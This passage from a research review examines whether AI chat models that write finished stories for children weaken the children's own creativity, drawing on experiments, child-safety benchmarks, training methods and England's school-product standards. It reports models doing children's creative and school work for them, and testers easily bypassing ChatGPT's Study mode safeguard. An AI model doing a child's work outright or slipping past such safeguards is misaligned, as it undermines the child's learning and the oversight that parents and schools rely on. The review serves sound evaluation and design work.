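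The result supports limits on finished answers in mathematics homework, but it may not apply to a dragon story. The exam tested whether students could reach correct answers by methods they had just practised, and a student who copies a solution skips that practice. A child who hears a story may pick up ideas about how stories work, as the children in the Alternative Uses experiment seem to have picked up what an unusual use sounds like. The dragon story also has no correct answer to hint towards, as a mathematics problem does. The students were much older than six and were preparing for an exam, while a child asking for a dragon story may only want to be entertained.

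Kumar and colleagues ran a closer comparison with 1,100 adults. In the first of two experiments, 460 people thought of unusual uses for three objects, spending two minutes on each. One group saw seven AI-generated uses for each object, another saw seven AI-generated strategies for thinking of uses, and a third got no help. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute and thought of uses for a new object without help. Software trained on human ratings scored the ideas for originality.

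The second experiment used puzzles in which people find one word that goes with three others. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book". During practice, an AI gave one group its answers and another group words related to each clue. A third group had no help. All 640 people then tried two new puzzles alone.

| AI help during practice | Later uses for a new object | Later word puzzles |
|---|---|---|
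| Finished ideas or answers | No clear difference from no AI | No clear difference from no AI |
| Strategies or hints | Less original and more alike than with no AI | 10.6 percentage points less accurate than with no AI |

The hints harmed people's later work more than the finished answers did, at least when each is compared with no help. Many advocates of scaffolding would expect the opposite. The direct comparison between the two AI groups is weaker evidence, because the difference could have been due to chance in both experiments.

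The hints were also poor scaffolding, because they were fixed text that didn't respond to anything the person had tried. They took time to read, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that the extra reading may have tired people or interfered with their own thinking. A contingent tutor would have stayed quiet while someone was doing well. The experiments show that a hint can be worse than no help, but they don't test help that adjusts to the learner.

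People could easily ignore the finished ideas, too. The AI's uses scored nearly half a point higher for originality, on a five-point scale, than the ideas people submitted after seeing them. People also submitted almost two fewer ideas per object than the AI had shown them, so they can't have copied the whole list. They still had to come up with their own answer, unlike the child who receives the story of Gus.

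A longer experiment better shows what happens when people rely on finished ideas for several days. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave 61 students creative tasks every day for a week. Half of them used ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth, and everyone worked alone on the first and seventh days and a month later. On the sixth day, the ChatGPT group's novelty score was 39.8, against 14.8 for the students working alone. The next day, without ChatGPT, the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

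Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT confines people's creativity in the long run, but their figures show that the benefit disappeared, not that ChatGPT did harm. Students who had used ChatGPT did about as well alone as those who hadn't. Two of the later measures slightly favoured the students who had used it, though with so many measures, those differences may be due to chance.

The evidence that ideas became more alike is stronger. The researchers gave each group a similarity score based on the meaning of the students' answers. The two groups started at about the same level, but a month after the experiment the ChatGPT group scored 0.39 and the other group 0.33. If the same thing happened with children, each child's stories might be as good as before while the stories across a class became less varied, which scoring the stories one at a time would not reveal.

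### Younger children and longer periods

The evidence is most limited for children under seven. Ye and colleagues tested a system called Colin, which uses questions to help children make up stories, and found that children aged five and six couldn't make new stories afterwards. Older children could use what they had learned, according to Fan and colleagues' summary. This age difference is consistent with the weaker results for kindergarten children in the experiment with wordless pictures. The younger children may not have been able to make such stories before using Colin either, so the result doesn't show that Colin made them worse.

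*Lower engagement of cognitive control, attention, modulation networks and lower creativity* is a brain-imaging study in which 15 children aged six and seven and 16 adults each spent five minutes creating something in conversation with ChatGPT. The children were less creative and showed less activity in brain networks involved in control and attention. Children this age differ from adults in attention and self-control even without ChatGPT, so the comparison can't show how ChatGPT affects them.

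The studies of younger children are also very short. Children used Tellimation for one session each and played Tinker Tales for only a few. Each child in Fan and colleagues' study spent only 20 to 30 minutes making a story with the AI. Fan and colleagues and Cavez and colleagues both write that a longer study would be needed to show whether children become better storytellers. *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (Gupta and Shabista, 2026) proposes ways to test whether regular help from AI weakens people's ability to generate ideas, but the paper is theoretical.

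A suitable experiment would be simple to describe. For several months, one group of five- and six-year-olds would get finished stories from an AI whenever they asked for one, a second group would get help that adjusted to what they said, and a third would carry on as usual. Each child would then invent a story for an adult who didn't know which group the child was in. The difficulty is the number of children. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about this many:

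n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

A difference of 0.3 standard deviations would be worth knowing about, but detecting it would take about 174 children per group, or more than 500 across three groups. The studies by Chin, Choi, Cavez and Fan and their colleagues included 70 children in total.

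## How deployed chat models respond to children

Researchers can study how chat models reply to children without recruiting any. They have one language model play a child talking to the chat model, and another grade the conversation. KORA, a 2026 benchmark for comparing models, works this way and covers 25 risks to children. Risk 8.2 covers cases similar to the dragon request. A model fails on this risk if it solves problems or "provides creative output so readily that it discourages the child" from thinking hard, being curious or struggling.

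In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin reports that the models scored 14% on this risk, among the lowest scores in the benchmark. This is good evidence that models do too much for simulated children, but much weaker evidence about requests for stories.

### From a risk to a graded conversation

KORA's software combines each risk with three age groups (7–9, 10–12 and 13–17) and ten motivations that a child might have. The six-year-old with the dragon is just too young for the youngest group. For each combination of risk, age group and motivation, GPT-4o writes eight scenario outlines. These settings produce 6,000 outlines, including 240 for risk 8.2. GPT-5.2 expands each outline into a full scenario, and DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the child.

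The simulated child sends three messages, and the model under test answers each one. GPT-5.2 then reads the conversation and grades it failing, adequate or exemplary. GPT-5.2 is the only judge by default, but a tester can add more, and the software then takes the middle grade. GPT-5.2 was also one of the 32 models tested, and models sometimes favour text like their own. Any such bias can't have decided the overall ranking, because Anthropic's models scored highest.

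Three replies are too few to show much of what scaffolding theory describes. Wood's rule doesn't apply to the first reply, and it applies to the other two only if the simulated child attempts something. Fading would take much longer to appear.

Suppose a model asks a child what the dragon wants, and the child answers "I don't know." If the model then offers two possible wishes, it is following Wood's rule. A judge using the definition of risk 8.2 could still decide that the model offered its ideas too readily. The definition doesn't mention earlier attempts or children who only want to listen, though a particular scenario may include these details.

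The judge can assess how much the model supplied and how soon, but it also can't detect discouragement, because the simulated child is instructed to send three messages. A real child might have stopped after the first story or started a better one on paper.

### What the 14% measures

Herlin doesn't explain how three grades become one percentage. The documentation for KORA's software includes a sample result with 42 conversations, 3 graded failing, 25 adequate and 14 exemplary. Those grades could produce very different percentages depending on the method.

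| Possible method | Score for the sample | Conversations failing if the score is 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Share graded adequate or exemplary | 93% | 86% |
| One mark for exemplary, half for adequate | 63% | 72% to 86% |
| Share graded exemplary | 33% | 0% to 86% |

The half-mark method is plausible because KORA's later test of apps scores each conversation 0, 1 or 2. If either of the first two methods is right, at least 72% of the conversations on risk 8.2 failed. This figure doesn't measure how often children's requests get a finished answer in everyday use, because the software builds every scenario around a risk.

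Risk 8.2 also combines creative output and solved problems with making decisions for the child and discouraging disagreement. A model could fail by writing a poem, working out a sum or telling a child which friend to trust. Neither Herlin nor the documentation gives the number of creative scenarios. KORA supplies ready-made scenarios with its code, so anyone could sort them by hand and calculate a separate score for stories, pictures and songs.

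Homework also carries the risk of academic dishonesty, on which the models scored 16%. The two risks probably overlap, because a model that writes a child's school essay could fail both. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73% on academic dishonesty, so chat models don't have to score low. Newer models weren't reliably better. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points higher overall than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2.

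A model's overall score is a poor guide to how it handles creative requests. The behaviour that best predicted the overall score was suggesting that the child involve a parent, teacher or other trusted adult, which suits a child in distress but would be an odd response to a creative request. Herlin's *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer* reports that MyDD.ai's product scored 88.3% overall but 61.9% on developmental risk, the category that includes risk 8.2. The company's chief executive called this "a blind spot".

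Models showed a similar weakness in help with learning, but not in creativity, on another benchmark. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* covers ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations with teenagers and adults, and measures desirable and harmful behaviours separately. In learning and skill development, models showed the desirable behaviours in 45.9% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in only 16.3%, both the lowest results across the benchmark's 14 areas. In creativity, they showed the desirable behaviours in 80.5% of tests. This doesn't contradict the KORA result, because a model can praise a teenager's idea, which might count as desirable, and then write the whole story.

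### Testing the apps themselves

KORA's model scores don't account for the system prompts and filters that companies add to their products. KORA's later *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* tested 11 apps as a child would find them. The judge failed 47% of the 1,144 conversations. Apps built for school did better than companions and general assistants, which suggests that design matters.

The app test doesn't change the findings on creative requests, because it gives no separate result for risk 8.2 and leaves out children under ten. Each app had only four conversations per risk, so a single different grade would change its failure rate on that risk by 25 percentage points. KORA's revised list has 26 risks, but no newer score for risk 8.2 has been found.

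Some companies offer more gradual help as a setting. ChatGPT's Study mode, for example, is supposed to guide students through a problem instead of answering it at once. According to Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026), Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers in October 2026 and found flaws in its safeguards. Begeek's *ChatGPT : un rapport alerte sur les risques du mode destiné aux adolescents* (2026) adds that the testers could easily get around Study mode. OpenAI disputes that the tests fully reflect how its protections work. A mode that teenagers can easily bypass helps those who want guidance, but it does little to keep the rest from getting finished answers.

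### Telling a model that the user is a child

KORA ran every test twice, once without any age and once with a system prompt that gave the child's age range. Every model did better when it had the age, by 26 points on average. Herlin lists the gains in five of the eight categories:

| Category | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Physical and legal safety | 27 |
| Online safety | 27 |
| Educational integrity | 21 |
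| Psychological and emotional safety | 14 |
| Bias and societal harm | 8 |

Herlin presents these figures as the biggest gains, but they average only 19 points, while the average across all eight categories is 26. If the categories count equally, the other three, which include developmental risk, must have gained about 37 points each. Stating the child's age may therefore have had a very large effect on finished answers, or the two sets of figures may come from different calculations. Herlin gives no separate figure for risk 8.2.

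Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) compared different child cues more carefully in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*. Their benchmark, KIDBench, has 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask, each in three versions. They gave the questions to 13 models, and another model scored the replies from 1 to 5.

| Version | Example | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | "Is it okay to lie if it makes someone happy?" | Baseline |
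| Implicit cue | The child first mentions praising a school friend's funny-looking drawing | +0.887 |
| Stated age | The question has no cue, but the system prompt gives the age as 7–11 | +1.667 |

The models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 without a cue, and all of them scored above 3.8 with a stated age. The smaller Llama models gained only a little from implicit cues, so a hint in the child's wording is less dependable than a stated age.

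The gains from cues that the user is a child partly reflect how replies were scored. The judge required language suited to a child even when nothing in the question suggested one, and it found a developmental mismatch in 88% of replies to questions without cues. But an adult-level answer is reasonable if an adult may have typed the question. When the question states an age, the model can match the judge's standard, so scores would rise even if the model were no more careful in general. Cues can also make replies less accurate, as the share containing factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6% with implicit cues.

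KIDBench can't show whether cues make models leave more of the work to the child, because it has no dimension for preserving the child's own work. It scores content safety, developmental appropriateness, emotional support, moral guidance, boundary-setting and cultural alignment, and none of its ten question categories concerns creative work. The story of Gus, told in simple words with a kind ending, could score well on every dimension that applied to it.

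That omission could affect products as well as scores. Arif and colleagues also used the judge's feedback to revise replies, then trained child-safe models on them. A company that did the same for a storytelling app would get a gentler model that is easier to understand, but the training would not encourage it to let the child choose the ending.

ImpactBench provides some evidence that a cue that the user is a child can reduce scaffolding. Models were 26.7 percentage points less likely to offer steps for the user to attempt independently when the user was a teenager than when the user was an adult. The benchmark adapts each situation to the user's age, so part of the difference may come from changes in the task, such as a school task replacing a work task. The result still makes it risky to assume that a model will leave more of the work to the user whenever it has evidence that the user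 is young. A developer who wants this behavior should request it in the system prompt, as well as giving the user's age.

### Why models complete vague requests

A chat model can ask a question before it writes a story if a system prompt tells it to, so the habit of finishing stories probably comes from training. A language model first learns from text in which a title or a request is often followed by a complete piece of writing. Developers then typically refine the model using ratings of single replies. People or other models choose the better of two replies to the same message. The developer trains a scoring model to predict those choices, then adjusts the chat model so that its replies score highly.

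A rater who compares the story of Gus with a question about what the dragon wants sees one response that completes the child's request and one that delays it. The rater doesn't see the child's answer or the story that follows, the only places where the question's benefit would appear.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that models tend to assume one meaning of an ambiguous request because of how replies are rated in training. They simulated the rest of the conversation before deciding which reply was better. Models trained on these judgements gave better answers to ambiguous factual questions. This supports the explanation but does not show that ratings are the only cause.

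Chat models rarely ask clarifying questions. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in recorded conversations and found that the models were about a third as likely to start a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tried to change this in *CollabLLM* by training models on the outcome of a whole conversation. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation several times. The software scores every continuation for task success and interactivity, subtracts something for length, and gives the reply the average:

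score of a reply = average of (task success + interactivity − cost of length)

Suppose a user wants a comic story about a dragon dentist, and a chat model could reply with a story about Gus or with a question. A rater would give the story 7 out of 10 and the question 4. After a rewrite, though, the conversation that began with the story scores 6, while the one that began with the question scores 8. Training would therefore favour the story if it scored single replies, but the question if it scored whole conversations. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI, training the AI on whole conversations raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

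Those results are good for an adult who needs a document, but a child who saves time on a story may do less of the inventing. In the document-writing task, success also depended on how closely the final text matched a target text that the simulated user was supposed to want. This kind of training rewards a model for asking what the dragon wants because the answer helps it write the right story for the child. The training also presupposes that the child already has an answer, when the purpose of scaffolding may be to help the child invent one.

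A developer could instead score how many of the story's main choices the child made. That would reward a model for leaving the ending open, but it could also reward asking too many questions, much as WriteAid kept giving hints to pupils who needed an answer. Scoring what children can later invent alone would be closer to the aim of scaffolding. Developers can't measure this with a simulated child, because the model playing the child could already write stories before the conversation.

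A model that starts with a question may still do the student's work two messages later, so a test that scores only first replies can miss this. In one ImpactBench conversation, a model asked for a student's own ideas and then supplied a thesis, an outline and a complete essay.

### Scaffolded replies in real conversations

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, examined 128,569 real conversations about coding and writing from three public collections. They labelled a reply as scaffolded if it gave help, such as feedback, a hint or an explanation, but left the user to continue the work. They labelled a user's message as constructive if the user elaborated, tested, revised or extended an idea.

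In conversations about writing, models scaffolded 19% to 24% of their replies, depending on the collection, and usually just delivered what people asked for. Only 1.5% to 5.2% of users' messages in those conversations were constructive.

Conversations with at least one scaffolded reply contained 1.57 to 2.49 times as many constructive user messages as those without one, across the six combinations of collection and task. Chen and colleagues adjusted these ratios for whether users had said they wanted to learn and for other features of the conversation. Part of the difference came from length, because longer conversations give the user more chances to write something constructive and are also more likely to include a scaffolded reply. If each reply has a 30% chance of being scaffolded, a conversation with two replies has a 51% chance of containing one, and a conversation with eight replies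 has a 94% chance. When the researchers compared the number of constructive messages per user message, the ratios fell to between 1.36 and 1.70.

Scaffolded replies and constructive messages are still correlated after adjusting for stated learning goals, but this is only a correlation, and the user's interest in the work could produce both. Someone who writes "I tried making the dragon lonely, but the ending feels flat" has already done something constructive, and feedback is a natural reply. A request to "make a story about a dragon" will probably get a story. The adjustment removes only part of the difference in interest, because many people who enjoy working on an idea never mention wanting to learn. Chen and colleagues say that their labels don't show lasting learning or the effects of teaching.

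Feedback had the clearest link to constructive messages, followed by explanations. Conversations in which the model asked questions had little or no advantage over other scaffolded conversations, and sometimes had fewer constructive messages. This doesn't show that questions discourage people, because models may ask more of them when a user has said very little. But the study also doesn't show that a question is the best reply to a child's first request. The collections come from general users, and the study doesn't report separate results for children.

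### Simulated children and model judges

A simulated child may be too cooperative to test scaffolding properly. In Choi and colleagues' study, real children often declined a general invitation to add to the story. A language model playing a child may answer every question because it was trained to be helpful, like other chat models. A system that asks many questions could then do very well in testing but lose real children's interest after a minute. Testers could also make the opposite error by instructing the simulated child to keep demanding a finished answer. In ImpactBench, experts considered 81.4% of sampled conversations realistic, but also judged that 70.9% put significant or extreme pressure on the model.

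KORA's developers acknowledge that they can't be sure their simulated children talk like real ones. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) bases its simulated children on developmental psychology, which gives testers a reason for each child's behaviour. But a simulated child built to follow a theory can't provide independent evidence for that theory. The youngest of the benchmark's four age groups is 6–8, which includes the child with the dragon.

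Model judges also need checking against people. KORA's software documentation and published summaries don't report how often its judge agrees with human experts. In ImpactBench, the majority verdict of an outside expert panel matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the experts often disagreed with one another, and on some behaviours their agreement was close to chance. When experts can't agree on what counts as supporting someone's own thinking, a judge's consistent grades may reflect only one opinion.

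In *SproutBench*, Xing, Wei and colleagues (2025) report a higher kappa of 0.78 between a model judge and three child development psychologists. Their benchmark includes questions for children up to age six, but none of the four behaviours it tests at that age involves making something. The paper also describes the scoring inconsistently, attributing it to a model in one place and to experts in another. Neither kappa applies directly to KORA, which uses a different judge and asks it about different things.

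Benchmarks can also use different criteria for a good reply. In Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old*, a benchmark for young children's AI companions, a child mentions a skirt. The larger models asked for details, such as its colour and whether it had a bow, and failed because they were collecting information about the child's clothes. The smallest model passed with a friendly remark and a question about whether the child liked skirts. Asking what a dragon is wearing would not raise this concern, so a storytelling system that keeps asking for more detail needs to keep its questions on the invented character.

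Human testers avoid some of these problems, but they are slower. Common Sense Media's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* explains that automated methods can run at scale but struggle to validate what they measure or to test the real product, while methods that rely on people get closer to the product but can't keep up with its changes. For creative requests, a sensible compromise would be to have adults who know young children grade a sample of the replies and check where the model judge's grades differ from theirs.

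Even a perfect judge would measure only what the model did, not how it affected children. KORA's developers say a low score indicates a risk and doesn't prove harm to any child, and MIT Media Lab says its scores don't directly measure effects on users. The distinction matters for risk 8.2 because hearing an AI's finished ideas slightly improved children's own ideas in the experiment by Armitage and colleagues. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* announced $2 million for a research network developing ways to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children. Some of that money could fund the long experiment with young children that is still missing.

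## Written rules and how they would handle creative requests

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), a set of safety standards for products sold to schools and colleges in England, includes a rule against AI products giving learners finished answers. The rule resembles Wood's in some ways, but its wording suits problems with right answers, so a child who asks for a story could get very different replies from two products that both follow it.

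### England's standards for school products

The first version of the standards, the Department for Education's *Generative AI product safety expectations*, set outcomes and let suppliers decide how to reach them. On 19 January 2026 the department added a section on cognitive development that is much more specific about how a product should reply. Under this section, products should not by default provide "final answers, full solutions, or complete worked examples". They should start with hints or partial steps and gradually add detail (progressive disclosure). A product should ask the learner for input, such as a first step, before answering or explaining anything, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt".

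The department doesn't use the word "scaffolding", but its expectations overlap with the theory.

| | Scaffolding theory | English standards |
|---|---|---|
| After a failure | More help at once | More detail, gradually |
| After a success | Less help next time | Nothing specified |
| Most help allowed | The next action (level 5) | The full solution, after a genuine attempt |
| Over weeks or months | Fading, according to later writers | Nothing specified |

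Progressive disclosure covers only half of Wood's rule, because it increases help but never requires reducing it. It also allows the whole solution to be given after one genuine attempt, a bigger jump than Wood's scale allows. This may do little harm with a sum, since a pupil who has tried the sum can compare methods.

The Department for Education also expects products to detect and report cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do thinking that one would otherwise do oneself. Its examples include clicking a button to reveal a solution, pasting text into an answer box and choosing an option such as "complete this for me". Teachers should get regular figures on how often learners ask for offloading and how much of it the product provides.

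Suppliers should publish a child-development impact plan that includes outcome measures. A company with a storytelling product could measure how well children invent stories without it. But the department doesn't specify which measures to use, so the company could instead count how many stories children finish while using the product.

Some of the demand for these expectations came from pupils. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies connects them to a "schools mode" that pupils proposed in discussions about AI in education. Davies suspects that many products in schools would not yet comply, and notes that suppliers build them on models tuned to give fast answers.

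The standards are guidance with no penalty for ignoring them, although schools can use them when choosing products. On 10 November 2026 the department published plans for a certification scheme. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the government would run it and might make participation a legal requirement if uptake is low. To be certified, companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). The current standards only advise designers to do this.

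How a certifier should interpret the standards is still unsettled. In *Call for Submissions*, the University of Oxford and the department invited people to send in, by 16 October 2026, imagined products that would meet the standards, products that would fail them and edge cases that raise real questions of interpretation. Checking actual products is also difficult. The EDDS Institute told Parliament that certification schemes for education technology rely heavily on vendors' own documents, with little independent verification. To check for finished answers, a certifier could send every product the same requests and publish the replies.

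Even a compulsory scheme based on these standards would not apply to a chat app on a parent's phone, because the standards cover only products for education. General chat apps may not be welcome in classrooms in England either. Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) attributes the view in its title to Paul Waugh, an education minister.

### Writing aids and creative work

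Suppliers have to state which of eight use cases apply to their product. The section on cognitive development names three of these: personalised learning and accessibility, digital assistants, and learner engagement. It leaves out research and writing aids, which the sections on filtering, monitoring, emotional development and mental health all include.

Writing aids are not exempt, because the department describes its list as "not limited to" those three. But it seems to expect writing aids to produce more finished work. It says products should put some obstacle, or a teacher's approval, between coaching modes and modes such as writing aids, where it accepts that learners may get complete solutions more easily.

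That division makes sense for a student who needs a citation checked, but less sense for a child writing a story. The department's description of writing aids includes "topic ideation", or thinking of something to write about, which is much of the work a child might lose in a story. The department does name writing aids in its monitoring section, where it asks for figures on offloading. A supplier could therefore let a writing aid produce complete stories and report each one to the teacher.

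It is also unclear whether a story counts as a final answer. KORA's definition of risk 8.2 explicitly mentions creative output, but the English section doesn't. A supplier could argue that a request with no right answer has no final answer either. But typing "make a story about a dragon" is a lot like choosing "complete this for me". Counting the story as a final answer also better fits the section's aim of preventing "cognitive deskilling", though a supplier can't be sure that a certifier would agree.

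If a story does count as a complete worked example, the ban on such examples is stricter than scaffolding theory. Teachers often read a class a story before asking the class to write one, and Wood thought that learners need to recognise a solution before they can produce it. The department allows exceptions only in specific cases, and the one example it gives is reviewing prior knowledge. A teacher could still generate a sample story with a product made for teachers, because the section covers only products that learners use.

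The standards also say that products should not use phrases such as "I think", to avoid implying that software is a person, except in clearly framed role-play for teaching. The remark "I'd be nervous if a dragon moved in next door" would probably break this rule, though such remarks got young children talking in Wood's research. A supplier could reword it as "some people would be nervous". The department also objects to flattery such as "That's a brilliant idea", and to persistent questioning without a clear teaching purpose. Both limits suit creative work because praise can reward whatever the child says first, and a series of questions can feel like a test.

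### What developers, UNICEF and UK law cover

OpenAI's rules for teenagers concentrate on safety and schoolwork. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the principles for users aged 13 to 17 that the company added to the document setting out how its models should behave. Under these principles, the models should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexualised role-play, dangerous activities and eating disorders, none of which appear in the story of Gus.

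OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) goes further on learning, describing a Study mode that uses guiding questions and scaffolding. ChatGPT can suggest this mode if a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut with an assignment, and parents or teenagers can choose hours when it is on by default. The announcement uses algebra as its example and sets no rule for stories, pictures or songs. It presents creating things with AI as a benefit to preserve. OpenAI cites teenagers who used AI to develop audio games for blind students and a search-and-rescue system, which shows how much a finished product can matter when the maker has a purpose beyond practice.

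OpenAI also publishes safety policies for outside developers whose products serve teenagers. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* describes restrictions on harmful content for minors, such as material that promotes disordered eating or dangerous exercise. Rules of this kind determine what a story may contain, but not whether the child or the AI system invents it.

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, released the third version of its guidance on AI and children in December 2025. XUNICEF News and Views' *Guidance on AI and Children* (2025) lists the ten requirements in the guidance, which include safety, privacy, inclusion and children's best interests. None is specifically about creative work. CADE's *UNICEF updates guidance on AI and children amid rapid technological change* adds that the guidance comes with a practical checklist and covers newer issues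 such as AI companions.

In its own research, UNICEF treats creative work mainly as an opportunity. UNICEF Innocenti (2026) lists playing and being creative among AI's benefits for children, and describes cognitive offloading as AI doing a child's thinking on homework. It calls the evidence sparse, and UNICEF Canada (2026) describes the evidence on cognitive development as only just emerging. A company that wanted to limit the finished stories its AI writes for children could cite UNICEF's general concern for children's development, but not a specific rule.

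British law on children and chatbots also concerns other dangers. The Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to protect children from illegal and harmful content. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out government plans to keep under-18s away from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content and to stop other chatbots from offering children sexual role-play. MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026) reports that chatbots will also have to make under-18s take breaks. A break might interrupt the story of Gus, but none of these measures would stop a chatbot from writing all of it.

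### A rule drafted from the theory

Scaffolding theory suggests a simple rule for a system that receives a creative request from a child:

> Offer the child the next choice before making it.

A choice here means a decision about what the work contains or how it unfolds, such as who the hero is or how a song ends. The system offers a choice by asking about it or pointing to it so that the child can invent an answer. If the child can't answer, the system asks in another way, then suggests possibilities, and finally makes only that choice itself and offers the next.

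The increase in help after each failed offer comes from Wood's first rule, and the limit of one choice at a time comes from the top of the scale. The child goes first because of the principle of transfer of responsibility. As in Paley's classrooms, the helper may write down as many of the child's words as the child likes, because spelling and handwriting are not choices about the story. The draft doesn't require fading because experiments haven't shown that fading works better than constant help.

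The theory can't determine which choice comes next, because few parts of a story have to come before others. A designer has to decide, and can limit their own influence by having the system ask about something the child has just said.

A system that tells Gus's story and stops one sentence early doesn't satisfy the draft, because it never offered the child the hero or the problem.

A tester could score a conversation by listing the story's main choices and checking whether the child had a chance to make each one. Suppose the child names the dragon and chooses its problem. When asked about the place, the child says "dunno" and the system supplies one. The child never gets a chance to decide the ending. The system offered three of the four choices, so it scores 75%. The score depends on how the tester lists the choices. "One cold morning, the fire went out" contains a season, a time of day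 and an event, so one tester might count one choice and another might count three. They would agree more often if they scored only the hero, the problem and the ending.

### Four requests under both rules

The four requests differ in what the child wants, who set the task and how easily the child can reply.

| Request | Draft rule | English standards |
|---|---|---|
| "Make a story about a dragon" | Sensible if the child wants to make one | Depends on the type of product |
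| "Tell me a bedtime story" | Fails: the child has to become an author | No effect at home; too strict in a school product |
| "Write my homework story" | Fails: the system may write every sentence | Sensible until the first genuine attempt |
| "dragn sad no fire", from a child who types with eye movements | Sensible, but possibly slow | May count the child's typing aid as offloading |

Suppose the six-year-old who wants a dragon story uses a school product that its supplier calls a digital assistant. The product asks for a first step, and the child types "its green". If that counts as a genuine attempt, the product may return the story of Gus, who is also green, and the child will have chosen only one adjective. If it doesn't count, the product has to keep asking, and the standards don't specify how much more the child must do. The weakest pupils using WriteAid got stuck in much the same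 way.

Under the draft, the system treats "its green" as an answer to one choice and moves on to the next, perhaps by asking "What does your green dragon do all day?" The child doesn't need to pass a threshold to get help, and a single answer doesn't lead the system to supply the rest of the story. This is a clear advantage, but only if the child wants to make a story. The system can find out by offering to tell one or make one together.

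Under the draft, a child who asks for a bedtime story gets a question about the hero and then another about the problem, which is a bad result. The English standards don't apply at home, so they do no harm in this case. But if a child in a school reading corner asked a digital assistant for a story to listen to, the rule against finished answers would still apply, even if the child only wanted to enjoy listening.

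The draft needs to apply only when the child wants to make something, but the wording of a request doesn't reliably show this. A parent could turn on a storytelling setting at bedtime so that a tired child isn't asked the question.

Suppose a ten-year-old has to write 300 words about a dragon for homework. Under the draft, the child could choose the hero, problem and ending in three short answers, and the system could then write all 300 words. This would respect the child's choices but do most of the homework. In Paley's activity, taking dictation helps three-year-olds who can't yet write. But if a teacher has set the task so that children practise writing sentences, the same help removes the practice.

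The English rule works better at first. A school product would ask for an opening sentence or give a hint, and the supplier would report the request as offloading. But after the pupil made a genuine attempt, the product could show a "full solution". This lets a pupil check the answer to a sum, but with the homework story it gives the pupil a finished piece to hand in. A better final step would be a complete story about something else, such as a robot, which the pupil could learn from but not submit as it stands. The children in Armitage and colleagues' experiment improved even though the ideas they heard were for different objects from those in their test.

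The system also has to know that the request is for homework. A child who learns that the word "homework" leads to questions can leave it out. Teachers can set tasks inside school products, which makes homework easier to identify, but designers of a general chat app have to rely on what the child types. OpenAI's reminders are part of a product for teenagers, not ten-year-olds.

A nine-year-old who can't use a keyboard selects letters with eye movements and writes "dragn sad no fire". This already has a hero, a feeling and a problem. The draft rules allow the system to write the idea out in full and then ask what happens next, since spelling and grammar are not choices about the story.

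The difficulty is the time and effort each answer takes. Suppose this child can select five words a minute. Answering six questions with five words each would take six minutes. If the system offered two possibilities each time and the child picked one with a single word, the six answers would take just over a minute. With Level 4 help, the child invents less but may have enough energy left to finish. The child should be able to choose between answering in their own words and picking from two possibilities, and to reject both possibilities.

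A language disability can also make a child's request hard to interpret. If a child says "Dragon. Water. No!", the dragon might hate water, be unable to swim or have nothing to drink. Writing "The dragon was scared of the sea" would treat the system's guess as the child's choice. The system could instead ask "Is the dragon scared of the water?", which the child could answer with a nod or a single word. Some children will agree with any guess, so the system should make "no" as easy to answer as "yes".

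The English standards could be unfair to the first child. The department's examples of offloading include accepting an automatic suggestion that is longer than a few words and fills most of the answer. A child who types with eye movements may depend on such suggestions to say anything at all. The examples also include pasting text, and a child might write in a communication app and paste the result into the school product. In either case, the teacher's report could wrongly indicate that a child who was only saving some typing was avoiding thinking.

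The cognitive development section names three types of product, including those for accessibility, so it clearly covers this child. The Department for Education expects suppliers to adjust filtering for special educational needs and disabilities, but its expectations on offloading include no such adjustment. The department does refer suppliers to the Equality Act, which bars services from discriminating against disabled people. A supplier could rely on the Act to leave typing aids out of the count, but an explicit exception would be safer.

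The four requests suggest a longer version of the draft:

> When a child wants to make something, offer them the next choice in a form they can answer before making that choice for them. Let the child do whatever the task is meant to practise. If the child asks the system to decide, it may.

The second sentence has to limit the last one, or a ten-year-old could get the homework story by typing "you decide". The longer version gives better results but is harder to test, because a scorer has to know what the child wanted, what the teacher intended and how much effort an answer took. A transcript may not contain any of this.

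### Expression and play

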